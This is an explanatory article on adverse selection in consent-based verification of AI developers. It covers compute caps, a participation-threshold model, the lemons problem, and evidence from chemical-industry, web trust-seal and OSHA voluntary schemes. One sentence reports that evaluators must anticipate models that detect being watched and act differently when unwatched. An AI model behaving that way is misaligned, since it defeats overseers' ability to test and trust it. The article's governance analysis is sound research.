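# Adverse selection in consent-based verification of AI firms

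## What is consent-based verification of AI firms?

Consent-based verification is a way of checking whether companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) follow an agreed set of rules. An outside body checks only the companies that consent, and those companies can usually withdraw later. The idea appeals to people who want limits on the riskiest AI work and do not expect governments to pass inspection laws soon. The main objection is that the companies most likely to break the rules may also be the most likely to decline.

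### What an AI agreement might require

An AI agreement is a set of rules on the development or deployment of AI that states or firms accept and could break. This excludes many diplomatic documents. For example, nobody can break a joint statement of concern, so a verifier has nothing to check. Verification means that someone other than the firm checks whether the firm is following the rules. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, define it as making one party more confident that another is keeping its word, mostly by catching breaches. They focus on governments, mainly those of the United States and China, but note that many of the same methods would suit domestic rules for companies.

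One possible rule is a cap on the computation used to train a model. In training, a developer runs large amounts of data through the model and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. This takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, and that number is a rough proxy for how capable, and so how risky, the finished model may be. An agreement might forbid any training run above, say, 10²⁶ operations. A firm that wanted to hide a larger run would probably avoid using one huge data centre. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips, in different places, could carry out a large run together.

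A second kind of rule bans certain capabilities. For example, an agreement might forbid building or releasing a model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. Firms can hardly exceed a generous computation cap by accident, but they can break a capability ban unintentionally, because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it.

An agreement might also require safety tests before release. A firm could break this rule by skipping the tests or, less visibly, by misreporting the results or releasing a different version from the one it submitted. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart list confirming that the tester has the right model as one of the main difficulties. In 2024, they also thought the science of testing was too young to verify many important properties of a model. A firm could therefore comply fully with such a rule and still release a dangerous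 model.

### What a verifier needs from a developer

Outsiders can use some verification techniques, such as satellite imagery and intelligence work, without anyone's permission. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls these techniques unilateral. They can show roughly how a country is investing in computing and electricity, but cannot reliably show what the chips inside a building are computing. Harack and colleagues argue that finding this out requires the inspected party to take part and demonstrate its own compliance.

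A private developer starts taking part by sharing records. For a computation cap, the most important are logs of what each chip was doing. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which the data centre keeps a register of its chips' work and the verifier confirms as much of it as possible, partly by re-running samples of the work. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

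Suppose, for illustration, that a site has 100,000 chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ operations a second. Over 30 days the site has 72 million chip-hours, enough for about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations, well above a cap of 10²⁶. If the verifier confirms how 70 million of those chip-hours were used, the remaining 2 million could supply only 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations, about 7% of the cap, and the site passes. Fourteen such sites, each with the same remainder, could together supply slightly more than the cap. A single site of that size that the verifier never sees could supply more than enough operations for the whole forbidden run.

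Checking compliance with a capability ban or a testing rule requires access to the model itself. The developer worries that its weights, which are valuable to thieves and competitors, will leak during the test, while the verifier worries that the developer has supplied the wrong model. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a trusted execution environment could ease both worries. This is a sealed area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and keeps each side's secrets from the other. However, they doubt that 2024 chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

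Staff interviews need much less technology. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well, because both have strong precedents and can cover almost any claim a firm might make, from how it trains its models to where its chips come from. For example, an engineer may know about a training run that isn't in any log.

Data-centre visits are the most direct method. Inspectors count the chips, install cameras and return to check that no declared chips have left. Scher and Thiergart say that such visits could begin at once, whereas most of the methods in their survey needed years of research first. They add that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. Harack and colleagues similarly conclude that nobody can yet verify rules about data-centre computing, but that a few years of serious effort would probably make it possible. So the less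 mature the technology, the more a verifier depends on someone at the firm to let inspectors in.

### Compulsion and consent

A government can get that access by law. A statute can let an agency demand documents, enter premises and question staff, and can set penalties for refusal. Such a legal duty or power, which applies to firms whether or not they agree, is called a backstop.

In consent-based verification, an AI developer voluntarily signs an agreement with a testing institute or an auditor that sets out what the developer will show, to whom and for how long. The firm's consent is easy to confuse with a state's consent to a treaty, but a state that joins a treaty and writes it into domestic law leaves its own firms no choice. Scher and Thiergart, and Harack and colleagues, deal mainly with agreements between states, and Scher and Thiergart assume that governments will play a major part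 in AI development. Consent-based verification of firms is for situations in which governments have not taken that part, or have not yet decided to.

Consent-based verification needs no new statute, so it can start as soon as the two sides' lawyers settle the terms. Firms resist a process less when they helped design it and can leave it. Verifiers can also test immature methods on a small scale before anyone's legal position depends on the result.

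US politics also favor verification by consent. President Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news report on a later speech by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. An administration with this view is unlikely to seek powers of inspection, whereas a private contract between a developer and an auditor needs no action from Congress.

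Because verification requires a firm's consent, the firm controls the terms. It can refuse, show verifiers one data centre but not another, or withdraw when the questions become awkward. Uptake, the share of relevant firms that have joined, can therefore differ widely from coverage, the share of relevant activity (computing power, models, sites) that verifiers can see.

### What the United States and China have agreed

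Most discussion of an AI agreement centres on these two countries. As of early December 2026, they have agreed to talk and to warn each other of trouble, but not to inspections.

The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog*, which predates the 2026 deal, called the Lima statement the only concrete understanding on AI between the two governments. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

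The present arrangement dates from Xi's state visit to Washington in late September 2026. In *Urgent* (2026), China's state news agency, Xinhua, announced a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with a round due in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House published matching terms, but used "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for artificial intelligence. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident, and quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, warning against letting the dialogue drift toward global governance. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), the Associated Press judged that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs,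 though some experts thought the working groups were worth having.

On November 10, Bessent said in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, their third meeting of the year. According to the Chinese readout in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xi called for closer coordination against AI security risks and said that AI must remain under human control. A day later, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

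His wording varied, however. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reproduces remarks in which he spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" operations, and a verifier would need to know which he meant. Neither account includes inspections. That same week, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported new friction over them. Inspectors would have to count those chips. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

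Harack and colleagues sort possible AI agreements into families and estimate how well states could verify each one today and after five years of serious effort. Within political limits, states could already verify the sharing of knowledge about AI risks, which is roughly what the dialogue involves. They could not yet verify joint detection of AI emergencies, a more ambitious version of the incident channel, and the estimate for five years is only "maybe". Rules for data-centre computing are not verifiable today but would be after five years. Verification of rules for AI-enabled weapons, the group closest to Bessent's understanding on military decisions, would remain limited even then. The two governments have therefore started with the easiest subject and one of the hardest, and the rules that a firm-level scheme would check lie in between.

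Researchers from both countries are working on that middle ground. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (24 November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues discuss three approaches that could complement one another, based respectively on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They conclude that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing, as well as work with public authorities and industry.

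Nobody can observe a consent-based regime for an AI agreement in operation. The closest examples are the voluntary arrangements under which some developers already let government institutes or private auditors test their models or review their safety practices. These are imperfect comparisons because a firm that does badly in one has broken no agreement, so it has less reason to stay away than it would under a real regime. But refusing would look worse under an agreement, and it is hard to say in advance which effect would be larger.

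### Adverse selection

Adverse selection is a distortion that arises when people who know their own risk decide whether to take part in something. Health insurance is the standard example. Suppose half of an insurer's customers will cost it $1,000 each per year and the other half will cost it $3,000 each. Customers know which group they belong to, but the insurer does not, so it charges everyone the average, $2,000. Many of the healthy customers decide that this is a bad deal and leave. If all of them leave, the insurer collects $2,000 from each remaining customer but pays out $3,000, so it has to raise its price. If customers had many levels of health instead of two, each price rise would drive out the healthiest remaining customers.

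Adverse selection usually means that bad risks join, as when the people who most expect to claim on an insurance policy are the keenest to buy it. The claim about AI firms is that the bad risks stay out. Each firm has some violation propensity, the probability that it will break the rules in a given period, and it knows far more about that probability than a verifier does. Firms with something to hide have the most to lose from an inspection, so they should be the least willing to consent to one. An insurer would benefit if bad risks stayed out, but for a verifier it defeats the purpose, since the absent firms are the ones it most needs to inspect.

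This pattern, in which firms with a high violation propensity decline verification, is called selection out. The insurance pattern, in which such firms sign up, is called selection in, and it can occur when a scheme is lax. If the checks are easy to pass and membership impresses customers or regulators, a firm with a high violation propensity has a strong reason to join to improve its reputation. Which pattern occurs should depend largely on how strict the scheme is, so a designer who tightens the checks to reduce selection in may cause selection out.

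The main objection to consent-based verification is that the firms most likely to break an AI agreement are the least likely to consent to inspection, because they have the most to lose from it. The scheme then certifies firms that would have complied anyway and misses the rest.

Whether that is right depends partly on why firms refuse, which may have little to do with an intention to cheat, and partly on how voluntary schemes have worked in practice. Other industries have run them for decades, and some AI firms have accepted outside testing while others have not. It also depends on what a verifier can reasonably conclude from a refusal, and on whether the argument changes for a foreign firm or one founded after the scheme began. If nearly every firm joined, the few left outside might be harmless or might pose all of the risk. The last question is what governments, customers and suppliers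 could do about a firm that still refuses.

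## Why would the firms most likely to break the rules stay out?

A firm that accepts verification may win customers' trust, government contracts or gentler treatment from regulators, but it has to spend staff time and open its systems to outsiders. These benefits and burdens could be much the same for a careful firm and a reckless one, so the difference is that the reckless firm is more likely to be caught breaking the rules.

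### A model of the decision to join

The following numbers illustrate the argument. They are hypothetical, because nobody has measured these quantities for AI firms.

Let B be the benefit of joining and C the cost of taking part, both in the same unit, such as millions of dollars. Let v be the firm's violation propensity. If the firm breaks the rules, inspectors catch it with probability d, and it then loses L in penalties, customers and reputation. Its expected loss from inspection is v × d × L, so it joins only if

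B > C + v × d × L

or, after rearranging,

v < v\*, where v\* = (B − C) / (d × L).

Firms join if their violation propensity is below the participation threshold, v\*, and decline if it is above. In this simple version, B, C, d and L are the same for every firm, and nobody catches a firm outside the scheme.

Suppose there are ten firms, with violation propensities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and so on up to 0.50. These add up to 2.75, so an average of 2.75 firms break the rules each period. Let B − C be 11 and L be 50. The table shows what happens as inspections become more accurate.

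| Chance of catching a violation (d) | Threshold (v\*) | Firms that join | Members' share of all violations | Expected catches | Expected catches if inspection were compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.55 | 10 | 100% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.37 | 7 | 51% | 0.84 | 1.65 |
| 0.8 | 0.275 | 5 | 27% | 0.60 | 2.20 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 4 | 18% | 0.50 | 2.75 |

When inspectors catch 80% of violations, only the five safest firms join. These firms account for 0.75 of the 2.75 expected violations, so inspectors catch an expected 0.60. Compulsory inspection of the same quality would catch 2.20. When inspectors catch only 40% of violations, all ten firms join and the expected catch rises to 1.10. Perfect inspections catch the fewest violations, because only four firms accept them.

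### Strictness and uptake

Stricter inspection finds a larger share of the members' violations, but it also drives away the firms that commit the most. In the example, inspections catch fewer violations in total once d passes 0.44, the point at which the riskiest firm drops out. Under these assumptions, a designer who wanted to catch as many violations as possible would choose inspections that miss more than half of them.

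The same thing happens whenever firms' propensities are spread evenly upwards from zero and the riskiest firms are already staying out. Doubling d then halves the threshold, which halves both the number of members and their average propensity. Members therefore commit about a quarter as many violations as before. Inspectors find twice the share of those violations, so the number of catches falls by half.

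Heavier penalties deter firms from joining in the same way, because d and L affect the threshold only through their product. If L doubles to 100 while d stays at 0.4, the threshold falls to 0.275, the same five firms join, and inspectors catch only 0.30 violations. Lighter penalties have the opposite effect. If d is 0.8 and L is cut to 25, all ten firms join and inspectors catch 2.20 violations, as many as under compulsion. A scheme meant mainly to learn about violations could therefore inspect strictly and punish lightly. Aviation similarly separates incident reporting from legal liability, and *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI models once they are in use, recommends borrowing this practice.

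However, the product of d and L also deters members from breaking the rules, so a scheme gentle enough to attract reckless firms gives them little reason to behave better. A scheme's operators don't fully control L, since customers and courts can also punish a firm for what inspectors find. But the penalties that a voluntary scheme can impose itself are weak. Lenox (2003) points out in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* that fines set by an industry body may breach competition law, and that a firm can escape punishment by leaving.

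The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024 show what can happen when d is close to zero. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models and protect the weights, but nobody set up a way to monitor compliance. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored all 16 signatories on 30 indicators, using what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average was 54%, and scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Companies that had signed earlier tended to score higher.

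One would expect that order if careful firms need the least persuasion, but Apple signed a year after the first group and so had less time to act. The scores also count only public evidence. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have security reasons for disclosing little about that. The study therefore shows that firms with very different public records will sign a promise that nobody checks, but not which of them would have signed if the promise had included inspections.

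Firms can also influence d by choosing who inspects them. Several recent proposals would have private organisations certify AI developers against safety standards. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) objects that developers would typically select and pay these organisations, giving them a financial reason to be lenient. Suppose, in the model, that one verifier catches 40% of violations and another catches 80%, and customers value their certificates equally. Every firm, including the most careful, then has a lower expected loss with the lax verifier, so the strict one gets no clients. The strict verifier could survive only if customers knew the difference and paid more for stricter certification.

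### What a clean record among members shows

Suppose d is 0.8, the five safest firms have joined, and the inspectors report no violations at the end of the period. If firms break the rules independently of one another, this happens in about 52% of periods. But the chance that at least one of the five outside firms broke the rules in the same period is about 92%, and the report doesn't change that figure because the inspectors never visited those firms.

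The members' average violation propensity is 0.15, while the average outside is 0.40, so the members are not a representative sample of the industry. Applying their rate to all ten firms would predict 1.5 violations in a period, a little over half the true figure of 2.75. A longer record would not correct the error, because it would still cover only the members. Ten consecutive clean periods would be good evidence that the members are careful, but the public might also take them as evidence that the whole industry is safe.

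### The market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) is the best-known account of how hidden information distorts who takes part in a market. The owner of a used car knows whether it is good or bad (a "lemon"), but a buyer does not, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them, and the average quality of the cars on sale falls.

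Akerlof gives an example in which a car market disappears. The cars' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values the same car at one and a half times its quality, so every sale could benefit both sides. But at any price p, only owners of cars with a quality below p will sell. The average quality on offer is then p/2, which is worth 3p/4 to a buyer. This is always less than the price, so nobody buys.

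Strict voluntary verification loses the bad firms, whereas Akerlof's used-car market loses the good cars, but similar conditions make both possible. Akerlof quotes an insurance textbook's point that adverse selection is possible whenever customers can choose whether to buy, how much to buy and whether to continue. A firm under consent-based verification can likewise refuse, limit what verifiers see, or withdraw.

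He also describes an insurance case that is closer to verification. Employers' group policies, the usual form of medical insurance in the United States at the time, mostly covered people healthy enough to work. Insurance was therefore least available to the people who needed it most. Verification differs in that the firms do the selecting, not the insurers, but it also leaves out those that most need to be covered.

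### Who makes the argument about AI

Writers on AI verification seldom state the selection argument outright, perhaps partly because much of the literature, including the survey by Scher and Thiergart, concerns agreements between states. The main problem with those agreements is a party that signs and then cheats, whereas the selection argument concerns firms that never sign.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make the closest argument in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposes private auditors with deep access to the leading developers. They say that AI markets without credible audits are prone to adverse selection, because responsible developers pay more for safety while less cautious ones can make similar claims at lower cost. This is the lemons problem in the market for AI products, which audits are meant to solve by showing customers which developers are safer.

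Brundage and colleagues also see a problem with voluntary audits. Audits will always cost something, so if only some companies take part, the responsible ones may be at a disadvantage while the public remains exposed to the industry's weakest links. This is close to the objection to consent-based verification, but the participation threshold adds a claim they don't make, that the weakest links are the companies most likely to refuse.

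Other writers make the simpler point that voluntary rules don't reach firms that refuse them. *Beyond Training* rates twenty ways of governing AI models in use under four kinds of authority, and finds industry self-regulation the weakest. It concludes that voluntary rules create "a floor that binds only the signatories". The rating assumes no independent certification, so it is too harsh for a scheme with outside inspectors, but such a scheme would also struggle to reach firms that refuse. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes developers' safety commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul as pledges by self-selected participants. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) asks what happens when government oversight depends heavily on voluntary participation. None of the three explains which firms would stay away, or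 why.

### Do firms know their own risk?

In the model, each firm knows how likely it is to break the rules. This is realistic for a cap on computation, since a firm knows whether it is planning a forbidden training run. It is less realistic for a capability ban, which a firm can break unintentionally.

Brundage and colleagues think developers can only partly anticipate the risks of their own systems. They cite tests by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Those developers agreed to be tested without knowing everything the testers would find.

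Risky firms can end up joining a scheme because they underestimate their own risk. Suppose each of the ten firms believes its violation propensity is half its true value. The riskiest firm then estimates its own at 0.25, below the threshold of 0.275, so all ten join even though d is 0.8. Inspectors catch 2.20 violations in the first period, as many as under compulsion. This may not last, since firms learn from what inspectors find and can withdraw.

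Careful firms may also have a more accurate view of themselves. A developer that tests its models thoroughly will know about many of their faults, while one that hardly tests may believe it has nothing to fear. In that case, some careless firms would join and some careful ones would hesitate. Firms that break the rules deliberately should therefore be more likely to stay out than firms that break them by accident.

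### Does inspection change behaviour?

So far we have assumed that each firm is as likely to break the rules inside the scheme as outside it. If that were true, verification would reveal violations without preventing any. In practice, a firm that expects inspectors is likely to take more care, and it considers this when deciding whether to join.

Suppose membership halves a firm's violation propensity, and each violation is worth 10 to the firm. With d at 0.8, joining costs a firm v/2 × 40 in expected penalties and v/2 × 10 in lost gains, or 25v in all. The threshold rises to 11/25, or 0.44, and eight firms join instead of five. Expected violations in the industry fall from 2.75 to 1.85. The two riskiest firms stay out and account for just over half of the remaining violations.

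The result depends heavily on what a violation is worth. If it were worth 40, the threshold would return to 0.275 and only five firms would join. A modest saving on safety tests might be worth little, but a secret training run that put a firm well ahead of its rivals could be worth a great deal. A firm considering one would be the hardest to attract.

Membership could also make firms behave worse. Lenox warns that once firms are protected by belonging to a scheme that neither monitors nor punishes them, they may invest less in meeting its standards.

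The example also assumes that firms outside the scheme run no risk of exposure, but journalists, former employees and intelligence agencies might expose them too. A firm's decision therefore depends on how much joining adds to its chance of exposure. If a firm that broke the rules faced a 40% chance of exposure outside the scheme and 80% inside it, joining would add 40 percentage points, and all ten firms in the example would join.

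### Careful firms that refuse, and risky firms that join

Verification may also burden careful firms. According to a Lawfare article on cryptographic verification, companies fear losing the core insights behind their advantage to competitors. *Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) lists trade secrets, privacy and security among the common justifications for restricting outsiders' access to AI systems. A firm could use these as excuses, but Brundage and colleagues, who want much deeper outside access, accept that many safety and security details are legitimately confidential. They also expect the cost of an audit to rise with the level of assurance it provides, so a stricter scheme raises C as well as d.

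In the ten-firm example, suppose the two safest firms refuse verification solely to protect valuable secrets. At d = 0.8, the members are then the firms with propensities of 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25. Their average is 0.20, compared with about 0.31 for the firms outside. The firms outside are still riskier on average, but the gap is less than half as wide as before. Verification covers even fewer violations, and a refusal is weaker evidence that a firm is likely to break the rules.

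Inaccurate inspections can drive out careful firms first. *Audited Auctions* (2026), a study of harmful advertising, gives an example in which taking part is worth 1 to a beneficial advertiser and 2 to a harmful one. Auditors check one advertiser in ten, and penalise 40% of the beneficial advertisers they check and 50% of the harmful ones. With a penalty of 30, the beneficial advertiser would lose 1.2 on average, which is more than taking part is worth to it, so it would leave. The harmful advertiser would lose 1.5 on average, which is less than taking part is worth to it, so it would stay.

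Auditors this poor at telling good from bad would be an extreme case. But tests for dangerous capabilities are immature, and a developer might reasonably worry about a false finding. Accuracy may also be hard to improve. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that evaluators now have to work out how a model that detects it is being watched would behave when it isn't.

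The advertising example also drops the assumption that every participant benefits equally. A firm with a poor safety record may gain more from a certificate than a firm that customers already trust. Suppose the certificate is worth an extra 30 × v to each firm, the basic benefit falls short of the cost by 3, and inspectors catch only 20% of violations. A firm's expected loss is then 10 × v, so it joins if 20 × v is more than 3. The seven riskiest firms join and the three safest do not, which is selection in. Lenox reports that the dirtier firms also tended to join an American chemical industry programme. But if inspectors catch 80% of violations (d = 0.8), the expected loss is 40 × v, which is more than the extra benefit, and no firm joins.

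### Pressure from rivals

A firm's decision also depends on what its competitors do. An article in Lawfare on regulating the leading AI developers argues that competition is already producing a race to the bottom on safety. A firm that follows an AI agreement while its rivals ignore it may lose customers, staff and investment to them. States face the same difficulty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that a state that takes care alone may weaken its own AI industry and still suffer the hazards of other states' systems.

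This can cause members to leave one after another. Suppose that, for the five members at d = 0.8, each violation by an outsider lowers the value of membership by 3, because members cannot respond in kind. Outsiders commit an average of 2 violations per period, so the value of membership falls from 11 to 5 and the threshold falls from 0.275 to 0.125. Three members leave. Violations by outsiders then rise to 2.6 per period, the threshold falls to 0.08, and another member leaves, so only the safest firm remains. This resembles the collapse of the used-car market, except that the riskiest participants leave first.

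At least one developer has planned for this situation. According to *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival reached or neared a dangerous capability without adequate safeguards of its own. The policy was not part of a verification scheme, but a member of such a scheme would have the same reason to want an exit.

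Effective punishment might prevent the slide if enough firms accepted it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) uses game theory to study developers that can make safety agreements with one another. In the model, some unsafe development persists when safety is desirable but punishment is not highly effective.

Nobody inspects the firms outside the scheme, so members would often act on suspicion, without proof that a rival had cheated. A false rumour about a rival's training run could be enough to make a careful firm leave.

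## Did this happen in earlier voluntary schemes?

Researchers have compared firms that joined voluntary schemes in other industries with those that stayed out. If the participation threshold works as described, lax schemes should attract risky firms (selection in) and strict ones should deter them (selection out). The evidence for the first prediction is good, but the second is harder to test because strict schemes are rarer and smaller.

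### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, so the whole industry's reputation suffered. In 1989, the industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes that every member had to adopt. The codes listed more than 100 management practices, but each firm set its own targets and assessed its own progress. No outsider had to check the results, and in the programme's first decade the association expelled no member for falling short.

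King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied who took part. US factories above a certain size must report their toxic emissions to a government inventory whether or not they belong to any scheme, so King and Lenox could compare members with non-members. Their sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then estimated how much a plant would normally emit given its size and branch of the industry. They counted a firm as dirty if its plants emitted more than that.

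Firms were more likely to be members if they were dirty, large or well known, or if they worked in a more polluting branch of the industry. The estimates imply that a firm average in every respect had roughly a 3% chance of belonging in 1990. The chance rises to about 5% if the firm's plants were one standard deviation dirtier than comparable plants, and to about 9% if its branch of the industry was one standard deviation dirtier than average. A firm's line of business therefore mattered more than how cleanly it ran its plants. King and Lenox had expected both effects, because heavy polluters run a greater risk of accidents and lawsuits, and membership offers some protection when these happen.

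Members did not clean up faster than other firms. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990 the pace of improvement rose among non-members and hardly changed among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outside attention to the firms that had not joined. When they compared the two groups directly, members improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for fixed differences between firms. The evidence that joining did not speed up improvement is therefore firmer than the evidence that members improved more slowly.

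There are two reasons to be cautious about the evidence on who joined. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would make them look dirtier than they were. Firms were also joining a trade association that lobbied for them, and Responsible Care was a condition of membership. Many of the 130 members in 1990 had presumably belonged before the programme existed, so they never made a separate decision about it. Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 knew about the programme, and they were also dirtier than the firms that stayed out, though by a smaller margin.

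King and Lenox found no sign that the clean members then left to avoid being associated with the dirty ones, although Akerlof's used-car market suggests they should have. The few firms that left in those years were dirtier than firms that had never belonged. Lenox's later explanation is that the largest companies, such as Dow and DuPont, stayed and put up with the laggards because they had so much at stake in the industry's reputation.

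### Expulsion and outside certification

Responsible Care was one of several such codes. Nash, who surveyed the environmental codes of US trade associations, writes that they appeared only in industries that the public thought untrustworthy, inherently unsafe or lacking in self-control. *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (Lenox and Nash, 2003) compared four of the programmes using data on more than 4,000 US firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. More polluting firms tended to join at least one programme, while cleaner firms tended to join another. The programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members that broke the rules, unlike the less successful ones.

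This is what the theory predicts, but four programmes are too few to settle the matter. Industries may also choose how strict their rules are. An association whose leading members are already clean risks little by threatening expulsion, while one full of polluters would risk its own income. Strict rules would then be a result of cleaner membership rather than its cause.

Responsible Care later became stricter, which allows a comparison over time. King's article for the Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, says the association responded to the research by changing the programme's leadership and adding outside verification and a system for disciplining members. Outside certification became compulsory in 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* compared members' plants with those of other firms,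 using 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions, on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* and also found no significant effect. King is more positive, reporting that participants in his later research were more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste.

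The content of the codes may explain why certification changed so little. King and Lenox point out that Responsible Care told firms which practices to adopt but let them decide how much to emit. An auditor could confirm that a firm had a pollution-reduction plan even if its pollution never fell. Outside certification raises the chance of catching a violation only for the rules that the auditor checks, so a firm that polluted heavily but had its paperwork in order had no reason to leave.

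Darnall and Sides combined nine studies of voluntary environmental programmes, published between 1999 and 2007. Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008) reports that they also found weak performance among participants, and that Darnall attributed part of it to weak goals. Some firms outside the programmes had set themselves harder goals.

### Trust seals on websites

In the early 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from an organisation that vouched for their privacy practices. The best known was TRUSTe, which charged sites up to $7,999 a year. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) checked whether the sites deserved their seals. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites, gave each sign-up form its own email address, counted the junk mail that followed, and scanned downloads for spyware. Edelman discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's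 advisory board.

Of roughly half a million of the most popular sites, 924 held the TRUSTe seal, and 5.4% of these failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 2.5% of the sites without the seal. About 0.38% of the sites that failed had the seal, compared with 0.17% of those that passed. A customer who saw the seal should therefore have been slightly more suspicious of the site. The result held when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail.

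TRUSTe relied largely on sites' assessments of themselves. It had revoked two certificates in ten years, and Edelman counted 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards, none of which led it to require a change. The share of members that were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later tests also rose, from none of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 to 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006. Edelman suggests that the reputable early members gave the seal a good name, which less reputable sites then used.

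TRUSTe (2006) rejected these conclusions, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Edelman's own comparison of the rules suggests a better objection. TRUSTe did not limit how many emails a site could send or forbid bundled spyware, so a site could fail SiteAdvisor's tests without breaking any promise to TRUSTe. The study therefore shows that a lax scheme attracted sites that behaved badly in general, but not necessarily sites that broke its rules.

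A rival seal, BBBOnLine's privacy programme, examined applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, part of a network that handles consumer complaints. Only 3 of its 287 certified sites failed the tests, compared with about seven expected at the average rate. With so few sites, the difference could be chance. Among sites with forms or downloads, the estimate suggested a higher failure rate for certified sites, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

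The Better Business Bureau also offered a reliability seal, which involved much less scrutiny. That seal had some 50,000 members, while the privacy programme had issued 631 certificates. Edelman found that the reliability members were somewhat less trustworthy. The difference in size is the clearest evidence in these studies on strictness and uptake, because the same organisation ran both schemes. Demand was probably not the only cause, since the privacy programme also had a backlog of applications. It later closed to new applicants.

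### Schemes that inspect before they admit

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has run its Voluntary Protection Programs since 1982. To qualify for the top level, a workplace must have injury rates below its industry's average and pass an inspection by an OSHA team, which returns every few years. In exchange, OSHA exempts the workplace from routine inspections, though it still investigates deaths and complaints.

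OSHA has long said that serious injuries at member sites are about half as common as the industry average. Part of that gap exists because workplaces with poor injury records cannot join. The figure therefore can't distinguish unsafe employers that never applied from those that OSHA rejected. This distinction matters to a verifier because a rejected applicant has at least shown its records to an inspector, while an employer that never applied has not.

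Strict entry requirements did not guarantee that standards were enforced after sites joined. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that OSHA had let some sites stay in the programme after workers died there, and that OSHA's oversight had not kept up with the programme's rapid growth. Even after that growth, the programme covered only about 2,000 of several million workplaces.

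Such a small number is consistent with *Government Clubs*, in which Coglianese and Nash predict that participation in all but the most inconsequential voluntary environmental programmes will stay quite low. They argue that an agency takes a political risk when it rewards businesses it is supposed to regulate, so it offers modest rewards. Small rewards give every firm less reason to join, including careful ones.

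Outside audits can work when customers reward companies for passing them. Potoski and Prakash studied ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that requires a company to pass an audit, usually by an outside firm. They argue that the standard's good reputation with customers and others offsets the cost of joining. Across several thousand US facilities, they found that joining improved compliance with government regulations.

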